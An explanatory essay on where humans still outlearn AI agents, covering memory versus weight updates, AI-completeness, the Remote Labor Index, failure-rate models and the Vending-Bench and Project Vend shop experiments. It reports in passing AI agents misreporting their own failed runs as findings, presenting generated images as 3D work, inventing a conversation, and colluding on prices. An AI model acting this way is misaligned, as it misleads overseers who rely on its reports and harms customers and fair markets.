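# Where human learning over a lifetime still outperforms AI, and whether a simple algorithm could match it

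## What is being compared

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what earlier experience taught. People do it for most of their lives. A nurse or a plumber gets better over decades, mostly by doing the job, and may combine arithmetic from school with a trick a colleague demonstrated last week. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire nearly all of their ability before people start using them. People still do better than AI on some kinds of long and varied work. Some researchers expect longer memories and better notes to be enough to change that, while others think AI systems will have to keep training while they work. A more theoretical question is whether human-like learning needs complicated mechanisms or whether one short, general algorithm could produce it.

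### How a language model learns, and when it stops

Most of the AI systems that researchers now compare with human workers are built around a language model. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers $-\log p$, and so raises $p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. After enough repetitions, the weights hold much more than spelling and grammar. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, describe the result as a compression of world knowledge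 and habits of reasoning. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and the training program makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

Then the developers release the model and normally leave the weights alone, although they could keep updating them. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of repeated updates. An update that helps with one task can also damage performance on others. In the severe form, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new. Developers also do much of their safety testing before release, on one particular set of weights, and a model that changed every night would change faster than they could retest it. One exception is the company behind the coding tool Cursor,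 which has updated its own model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. But usually a session on Friday starts from the same weights as a session on Monday, and whatever a user explained on Monday is lost unless something outside the weights has stored it.

The simplest way for such a model to take in something new is in-context learning, which means using information in the text it is currently processing. If the prompt includes a firm's price list and its odd discount rules, the model can work out a quotation that no one trained it to produce. This requires no change to the weights, and the learning lasts only as long as the text stays within the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once.

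Notes can last longer when a model runs in a harness, the software around it that gives it tools and memory and carries out its actions. A model in a harness that takes many actions towards a goal is called an agent. The harness can save a note when one task ends and insert it into the context when a similar task begins. In *Memento-Skills*, the agent retrieves a relevant skill from a library, acts on it, and then revises the library based on the result. Zhou and colleagues compare such memory to a shopping list, which does not change the shopper's memory but turns a hard recall problem into an easy recognition problem. In their example, a coding agent has to add a feature to a large program, and the harness supplies the project's structure and conventions from stored files so that the model does not have to reconstruct them each time.

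*Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) points out that people can read notes, correct them and hand them to another agent, which gives notes a practical advantage over weights. If the harness appends every lesson to the context, the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of past tasks, $O(N)$. If it retrieves only a bounded selection, the amount stays constant, $O(1)$, but the agent then depends on the right notes being selected. The gains can still be large. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights stored verdicts on its work and corrections that arrived afterwards. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only consult a static library, and the method solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. The 2.6-fold improvement measures the value of accumulating notes, not how close the agent comes to a human employee.

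The remaining route is further training, in which someone uses the record of the agent's work to change the weights after all. What the model gains this way takes up no room in the context. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared this route with the use of context. They write an agent's behaviour as a policy $\pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities of its possible next actions given its weights $\theta$ and its context $c$. For a fixed architecture, experience can affect later behaviour only by changing $c$ or changing $\theta$. (Saved notes belong under $c$, because a note has no effect until the harness puts it into the context.)

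The team gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks from four environments: repairing reported faults in a Python library, writing code that handles files, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting faulty database queries. They presented each environment's tasks one after another and scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier ones. Without adaptation, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time on average. The best method of putting the model's past attempts back into its context raised this to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which compared 16 attempts at the same task and made the better-than-average ones more probable, raised it to 51.6%.

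Most of the gain came from the context. With past attempts available, the model looked things up less, which saved effort, but it also frequently skipped inspecting the case at hand and verifying the answer. Weight training helped restore those checks. The result doesn't show that context is better than weight updates in general, because the model was small and each stream had between 21 and 44 tasks. Mirtaheri and colleagues also cite an experiment in which weight updates did better than context on a different kind of task, following instructions against an adversary.

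A person has no comparable moment of release after which learning stops. People keep notes too, and a new bookkeeper may work from a checklist for the first few months. But she also learns each time she closes the accounts. By the tenth time, she no longer looks at the checklist and notices a wrong total before she can explain what is wrong with it. She never had to decide which of these lessons to store. Human skills fade without use, but learning a new accounting package does not usually make anyone forget how to drive.

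### AI-complete problems

People who expect machines to stay behind on some task often call it "AI-complete". LessWrong's *AI-complete* credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining the term, and Erik Mueller was already using it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation. The Jargon File's *AI-complete*, from a long-running dictionary of programmers' slang, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution presupposes general human-level intelligence, and calls such problems "just too hard". Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. The idea behind the term is that an engineer could not solve either problem separately, because doing either one properly draws on everything else a person knows.

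Montalvo modelled the term on NP-completeness, which has an exact meaning. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Given a map and a mileage limit, for instance, anyone can quickly check whether a proposed tour of the cities stays under the limit, while finding such a tour may take far longer. A problem $L$ is NP-complete if

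- $L$ is itself in NP, and
- a polynomial-time procedure exists that translates any problem in NP into $L$.

A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) stresses how much this explained, because thousands of problems from physics, biology and industry turned out to be the same problem as far as polynomial-time computation is concerned. None of them can be solved efficiently unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has disproved it, so even these problems are hard only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

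The term "AI-complete" copies the form of this definition but lacks the theorem. In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Yampolskiy tried to supply the mathematics. He imagined a "Human Oracle", a function that can compute whatever all human minds together can compute. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a polynomial-time procedure can convert any other oracle-solvable problem into it. He argued that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, meets this definition because any problem that people can solve can be put to the machine as a question.

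The argument works because a Turing test lets the examiner ask anything. Its weak point is the oracle, because nobody can write down the function that human minds jointly compute, so nobody can prove that it is hard in the way one can for the travelling salesman problem. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises the same objection to a later attempt at a proof, that a reduction to a problem about human behaviour needs a rigorous definition of that behaviour. An earlier formalisation, which von Ahn and colleagues published in 2003 and Yampolskiy reviews, calls a problem hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that it is hard. This definition is at least usable, but the problems that count as hard change as programs improve and opinions shift. LessWrong notes that people ordinarily use "AI-complete" to convey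 that a problem is qualitatively difficult, and it seems best to use the term only in that sense.

### Doing a task and learning to do it

Calling a task AI-complete expresses a belief that no simple, specific algorithm performs it. That belief does not imply the much stronger claim that no simple algorithm could *learn* to perform the task, though it is easy to infer one from the other.

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions at a given moment. A learning rule is the procedure that changes the policy in response to experience. If $\pi_t$ is the policy at time $t$ and $e_t$ is the latest experience, a learning rule $U$ produces the next policy: $\pi_{t+1} = U(\pi_t, e_t)$. The code for $U$ may be much shorter than a full description of the policy it eventually produces. $U$ also doesn't have to change the weights of a neural network. When an agent with a frozen model writes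 notes and later retrieves them, its policy changes because its memory has changed. *Memento-Skills* makes this point explicitly.

Much of the good evidence that simple policies fail at a lot of human work comes from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which ran on policies that people wrote by hand. Engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1994; first presented in 1988) reports between 300 and 15,000 rules. A moderately complex system took about two years to build. The specialists could rarely state everything that guided their decisions, and the systems failed abruptly, with no means of recovery, in cases the programmers had not anticipated. But these systems did not learn, so their failure shows how hard it is to write a policy down and is very little evidence of how hard it is to acquire one.

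Chess separates the two claims more cleanly. Beginners' books offer short rules, such as bringing the knights out early and keeping the king safe, and a player who followed only those rules, without calculating ahead, would lose to any decent club player. (Some care is needed with the word "short". "Examine every line of play to the end of the game and choose the best" fits in a sentence and plays perfectly, but no computer could finish carrying it out. Compact programs that look many moves ahead do play well, by spending a great deal of computation on each move. What nobody has managed to write is a short list of rules that finds strong moves from the look of the board.)

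Yet a short learning procedure did produce a strong chess player. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in 2017, started with the rules of the game and a network with random weights, and played against itself. At each move, the program used the network's estimates to decide which continuations to search, and the search usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the search results and the outcome of the game. The program played more games with the improved network and repeated the process. AlphaZero went on to beat Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs. The procedure can be described in a paragraph, but the network it produced consists of millions of numbers that nobody could have written by hand.

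Results in chess don't show whether a simple learning rule could master other work. Chess has exact rules, every game ends in a clear result, and a computer can play as many games as its owners will pay for. A shopkeeper goes through each season only once and may never find out which decision lost a customer. A simple learning rule may well be unable to master shopkeeping, but showing this takes more than pointing out that shopkeeping is complicated.

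### Four questions about a human lead

A human baseline is the measured result of people on the same task under stated conditions. Without one, a low machine score may only mean that the task is hard. The 49.4% from the experiment on context and weights can't show whether people are still ahead, because Mirtaheri and colleagues were comparing versions of one model with each other. A baseline also depends on which people are measured. Yampolskiy had to define two oracles, one for the best that any human mind can do and one for the average, and a machine can easily fall between them. People also do better on tasks when they are paid, so a formal model from 2007 that Yampolskiy summarises includes a term for reward.

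A fair comparison gives both sides the same information and tools. The same model weights scored 28.8% with an empty memory and 49.4% with a record of past attempts, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. If an employee has her files and a telephone while a model has only a single prompt, the comparison also measures the effect of the files and telephone. A comparison can also favor the AI, for instance when an agent gets sixteen tries and the person gets one.

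Earlier experience is harder to equalise, and perhaps nobody can do it fully. A language model has been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while an adult has had decades of seeing, handling objects and dealing with other people. An employer who only wants to know who does the job better today can ignore these differences. But they matter a great deal to the claim that people *learn* better, because someone who picks up a new programming language in a week may be drawing on ten years of using others.

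Finally, a comparison between humans and AI needs a date, because AI can now do several things once thought to require a human. Computers mastered chess early, and machine translation, which once appeared on lists of AI-complete problems, is now routine for language models. In 2012 Yampolskiy wrote that no program could turn a plain-language description into working software outside strictly restricted domains, and he classed programming as at least as hard as any AI-complete problem. By 2026 researchers were using a small model to repair faults in a public code library as an ordinary laboratory exercise. The model often failed, and meeting every unstated requirement as reliably as a skilled engineer is a harder standard than the one in Yampolskiy's statement. But his statement about what programs could do, though true in 2012, is no longer true, and quoting it without the year would mislead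 readers.

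## Freelance projects that combine many skills

A finished freelance job leaves behind a client's brief and a professional's work, so researchers can give the same brief to an AI agent and compare the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents this way on 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including architecture, video, 3D modelling, audio, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took 450 hours.

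Most of the projects come from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI hired 358 freelancers there and bought samples of their past work, along with the brief and files used to produce each sample. On average, the freelancers had worked 2,341 hours on the platform and completed 89 jobs, so the agents are compared with established professionals.

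An agent receives the brief and input files and returns the files the brief requires. Trained evaluators compare these with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as satisfying the brief at least as well. If the professional's version has a minor flaw, they forgive a similar flaw in the agent's. Three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The team first tried scoring with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy the items and still fall below a professional standard.

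### One commission

A client wants a new bathroom and a furniture plan for a flat. The agent gets a scan of the official floor plan in metres, a close-up of the bathroom, some photographs and a sheet of extra measurements. It has to redraw the scanned plan to scale as a clean computer-aided design (CAD) file, with the walls, doors and windows in the right places. It must then produce three bathroom designs with the toilet where the client marked it. Each design needs at least three realistic views, a materials board and the 3D model. The agent also has to draw six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches, pick one as final, and make separate plans of its lighting, electrical points, floor finishes and toilet installation.

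None of these tasks is unusual, but they depend on each other. If the agent misreads one measurement on the scan, a wall ends up in the wrong place in the CAD file and in all six layouts, and a sofa that fits on paper won't fit in the room. The views of the bathroom have to show the same room from different sides. The agent also has to remember, after about forty files, that the client wanted imperial units.

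The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from July 2026, describes how three newer models handled this commission. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was untextured and misshapen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 drew the most accurate plan and built the most detailed 3D model of the three, but the Center still judged that a client wouldn't accept it as finished work.

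### From 2.5% to 15.8%

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product that can carry out long tasks on a computer. Its automation rate was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. By the July 2026 update, the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Fable 5. Fable 5's rate covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center has since replaced the 16.1% figure with 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects.

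That is the most recent top score. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page doesn't include later models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the best rate today may well be higher.

The sixfold rise since the launch reflects better working conditions as well as better models. The launch agents spent an average of $2.34 per project, and those that operated a desktop normally had to finish within an hour. In July each agent could work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional applications, on a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The Center also added a second agent to the harness to critique each piece of work and send it back for revision. The published scores don't separate the effect of the models from that of the working conditions, though an employer deciding what to automate would buy both anyway.

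Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults evaluators described in roughly 400 evaluations at the launch. One deliverable could have several faults, so the percentages can add up to more than 100%.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some of the faults were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or a set of views in which the same house looked different from one picture to the next. The agents' few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Jobs in those areas tend to need one main skill, often one the models already had.

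### What the score leaves out

Human freelancers score 100% on this index by definition, because their work is the standard and, for most of the projects, a client had already paid for it. A human baseline in the sense used above would be the score of a second group of freelancers given the same briefs, but nobody ran that test. Some of them would presumably have misread the floor plan too, or handed in work the client disliked, so comparing 15.8% with 100% overstates the human lead by an unknown amount.

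The researchers left out tutoring and other work that requires contact with the client, work in teams, and work whose value shows only later, such as improving a website's search ranking. Much of that is probably harder for an agent than drawing a logo, in which case leaving it out raises the agents' score relative to the whole freelance market. But they also left out content writing, which lowers the score, because they judged that AI could already do many of the projects and that little would be learned from including them. The agents were also told not to ask questions, while a freelancer can write to the client about an ambiguous brief.

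Errors in judging matter more than usual when scores are so low. The team rechecked every AI success to guard against inflated scores. Two of the researchers also rechecked comparisons from 50 random projects and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With a sample of 50, the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, which is more than the launch score. The broad finding that the agents failed most projects still holds, but small differences between the early models mean little.

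The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge, which would make the test much cheaper. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge's acceptance rate matched the human rate of about 3%. The same judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The Center's explanation is that judging a 3D model requires opening it in the right program and turning it around, and operating such software is among the things agents do worst.

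### GDPval and the difference between tests

AI models did much better on another test from October 2025, OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* collected tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. The best models were approaching the quality of these experts' work, and had been improving roughly linearly over time. In the same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index succeeded at six of 240 projects.

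The two findings are compatible. GDPval compares single pieces of work, such as a report that a professional might write as part of a job, while the Remote Labor Index uses whole jobs, which took people more than twice as long on average. The two tests also cover different skills, so their results don't show that AI has the skills and lacks only the ability to combine them. Mazeika and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks, including GDPval, consist largely of programming or of research and writing. The Remote Labor Index has far more work that a person checks by looking or listening. An agent that can't tell whether a 3D ring looks right will fail the ring project even if it combines its other skills perfectly.

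Better evidence on combination comes from tests that score the parts and the whole of the same job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks that the staff of Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. In October 2026 the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every one of the tasks. (The organisation had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate it.)

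OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 office and technical tasks that each involve several programs, shows a similar gap. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that Opus 4.8 at its strongest setting earned 54.8% of the available partial credit and finished 20.6% of the tasks.

### The arithmetic of required steps

If a project has $n$ necessary steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the agent completes the project with probability $p^n$. For 20 steps, that is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ at 95% per step and $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ at 99%. Two agents that score nearly the same on tests of single skills can therefore differ by more than a factor of two in how often they complete whole projects. To complete nine out of ten 20-step projects, an agent needs to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

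The calculation assumes that the first error is fatal, but people make mistakes all the time and still finish things. Let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs before they do any damage, and assume for simplicity that a repair never breaks anything else. A step now fails only if the agent gets it wrong and also misses the error, so the probability of getting through it is

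$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-r).$$

For 20 steps at 95%, repair changes the result as follows.

| Share of errors repaired | Success per step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| Four in five | 99% | 82% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 90% |

Repairing four in five errors helps the agent as much as cutting its initial error rate from 5% to 1%. Repair may be the easier improvement, since checking a dimension is often simpler than getting every dimension right the first time. But the agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. The repair would have taken a minute, but Astra had not recognised the result as an error.

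The critic agent in the July harness is meant to raise $r$, and the Center for AI Safety found it helpful because agents tend to overrate their own output. But a critic with the same weaknesses as the worker will miss the same errors, and the AI judge's overly high scores suggest that these weaknesses are large wherever checking requires operating professional software. In the bathroom project, for example, a critic that looks only at the picture will approve it.

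A professional's earlier jobs presumably help most at this point. Someone who has had a client return a drawing because a door hit the bathtub will check the doors next time. The human work in the Remote Labor Index benefits from such experience, but the index doesn't measure anyone acquiring it, because every project stands alone and the agent carries nothing from one to the next. The Continual Learning Exam, described in a later section, tests whether experience carries over in this way.

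Success on one step of a real project is also correlated with success on others. An agent that can't use a CAD program will fail every CAD step, and an agent that has understood the brief will probably get many steps right. For a given average success rate per step, this correlation makes a completely correct project more likely than multiplying the per-step rates would suggest. This is partly why we can't assume that agents that met 65% of Epoch's requirements had the same independent 65% chance of meeting each one.

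### A constant rate of failure

Cutting a task into ever smaller steps turns the product into a curve. If the agent has a chance $\lambda$ of failing during each minute that a person would need for the work, it succeeds on a task of human length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}.$$

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a half-life for each agent, like that of a radioactive isotope, as the simplest model of how agents fail. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model interested Ord because it fits the picture of a job as a series of necessary steps with little recovery from earlier mistakes.

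The data came from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports how long people needed for each of 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each agent, the paper fits a curve that shows its success rate falling as the logarithm of human time increases. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined in the same way. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

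Ord's model makes a prediction about the two horizons that involves no adjustable number. Setting $e^{-\lambda t}$ equal to 0.8 and to 0.5 and dividing gives

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the ratios tended to be lower than predicted. The misfit was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizons METR put at 27 and 289 minutes on the original set of tasks, a ratio of 0.09. A constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon would put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes. It would also imply a 94% success rate on 27-minute tasks, where Opus 4.5 succeeded on 80%.

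Agents seem to fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would predict. The Weibull curve, $S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^k\}$, can describe this by adding one parameter, $k$, that lets the rate change during a task. The rate is constant when $k = 1$ and falls over time when $k$ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that published fits gave $k$ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

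There is another explanation, which Ord had already mentioned in a footnote to the first paper. Tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. Suppose that at every length 40% of tasks are of a kind on which the agent has a half-life of 30 minutes, and 60% are of a kind on which it has a half-life of 18 hours. Within each kind the failure rate never changes. The agent's success rate over the whole mixture is then

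$$S(t) = 0.4 \cdot 2^{-t/30} + 0.6 \cdot 2^{-t/1080},$$

with $t$ in minutes, which comes to 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes. These invented numbers reproduce both of Opus 4.5's horizons. At 27 minutes the hard tasks account for nearly all the failures. At 289 minutes the agent has almost no chance on the hard tasks, and the slow decline on the easy ones is all that remains of the curve.

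In a November 2026 preprint, Zhao proves that any curve of the shape METR fits can arise from a mixture of constant failure rates if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Such a curve can even come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent works. So the low ratio shows that a single constant rate is wrong for METR's tasks, but it can't show that the failure rate falls during a task.

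Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If each task has a constant failure rate, the chance that two attempts both succeed is $e^{-2\lambda t}$, the same as the chance that one attempt succeeds on a similar task twice as long. Zhao compares METR's curve for double successes with its curve for single attempts. If failure rates fell within tasks, the double-success curve should match single attempts at more than twice the length. Zhao found no clear case of this in any model. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results suggested that failure rates rise within tasks. In the newer data, this pattern depended on which tasks Zhao counted, and it disappeared for tasks whose length METR had measured with human attempts.

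The test relies on assumptions that nobody can check from these data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Its result could also simply mean that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Still, some of the evidence for mixed difficulty is fairly direct. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Apparently an agent tends to either always succeed or always fail at a given task, much more than the task's length would suggest. Finding out what happens within a task would require giving agents the same task at several lengths, such as the first quarter, the first half and the whole.

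The same doubt applies to the human results. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If they had failed at a constant rate, they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, which would be an important advantage if it were real. But he also noted that the human curve combines people of different abilities, and the success rate of a mixed group declines slowly on longer tasks even if nobody in it corrects any mistakes.

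Outside software, length may be the wrong measure of how hard a project is for AI agents. On OSWorld 2.0, success drops sharply as tasks get longer, as one would expect if each step adds a chance of error. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by the hours professionals had needed, the agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. Agents still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which is quick for a trained musician, yet they finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. These results suggest that many of the failed projects contained at least one thing the agent could not do, so a lower error rate on everything else would not have helped. They don't show that combining skills is easy, because a longer project may just contain more of the same work.

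## Running a small shop for months

Running a shop is a long job made up mostly of short, easy tasks. Every week the owner orders stock, sets prices, keeps the books, haggles with suppliers and turns down bad deals. Most mistakes cost a few dollars, so the earlier arithmetic, in which one uncorrected error ruins a project, doesn't fit a shop very well. A shop can survive many errors as long as the owner notices them, gets back to her routine and doesn't keep repeating them.

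### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation of such a business called *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with one vending machine and $500, and must pay a daily fee of $2. It looks up products on the web and orders them from wholesalers by email. It sends instructions to a second agent, which acts as a human worker and can stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. The main agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and search them later. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at the wholesale price.

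The simulator uses a formula to calculate what customers buy. For each product, a language model sets a normal price, normal daily sales and how strongly demand reacts to price. The simulator adjusts the normal sales for the price, day of the week, season, weather and variety of products on offer, then adds random noise.

Two models beat the human baseline in this first version. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 and OpenAI's o3-mini with $907, compared with $844 for the human. But the baseline is a single person who played once, for five hours, with no prior knowledge of the task, and got through only 67 simulated days. Dividing each gain in net worth by the number of days before sales stopped gives about $17 a day for Sonnet, $5.10 for the person and $4.70 for o3-mini. Sonnet was therefore ahead on both measures, but o3-mini finished ahead of the person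 only because its machine kept making sales for longer.

Some runs were far worse than the average. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing. The bad runs usually had a small cause. An email gave an order's delivery date, the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived, and the worker reported an error because there was nothing to stock. Checking again later would have solved the problem. In one run, Sonnet instead concluded that the business had failed, declared it closed, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In o3-mini's worst run, the model began describing its actions instead of calling the tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

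Backlund and Petersson tested the simplest explanation for the breakdowns, that the agent's memory had filled up. Across nine models, the day memory filled was only weakly correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167), and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. Both results count against that explanation, but averages for nine models can't show whether a particular run failed because a particular fact was no longer in memory.

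The successor, Vending-Bench 2, runs for a simulated year and scores only the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent still starts with $500 but now has a context of 69,000 tokens and uses 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, and concludes that even the top models achieve a small fraction of what a skilled person could. However, no person has earned that calculated amount, and someone new to the game might fall far short of it.

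A newer result comes from a version in which the models compete. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email each other and began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Because competition affects how much a machine can earn, the $11,182 can't be ranked against scores from agents that had no competitors.

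### Claude runs a real shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for what The Decoder describes as about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the workplace chat program Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and also acted as its wholesaler without telling it. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, under which it had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

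The shop lost money. Anthropic charted the shop's net value but gave no dollar total for the loss in the text. The steepest drop came from tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one as a joke, and others followed. Claudius bought a large batch and sold them for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without looking up the cost.

Claudius also made smaller but more puzzling mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one. In late March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent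 Andon Labs employee, and the next day promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Claudius did some parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service after an employee suggested one, and refused requests for dangerous goods. But Anthropic concluded overall that it wouldn't hire Claudius.

### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a more successful business. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the old model, and the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic again gave no overall profit figure, though, and conceded that the business couldn't yet reliably make money even on its most popular items.

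Claudius now had software for tracking customers and orders, a proper web browser, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. Anthropic counted this requirement among the most effective changes. A separate agent took over custom clothing and other merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit.

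Appointing an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which give up the whole price of an item. It approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A critic agent can similarly miss the errors of the worker it checks.

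New mistakes replaced the old ones. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans this kind of deal. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for less than California's minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive of the business, after a colleague claimed without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had voted for him.

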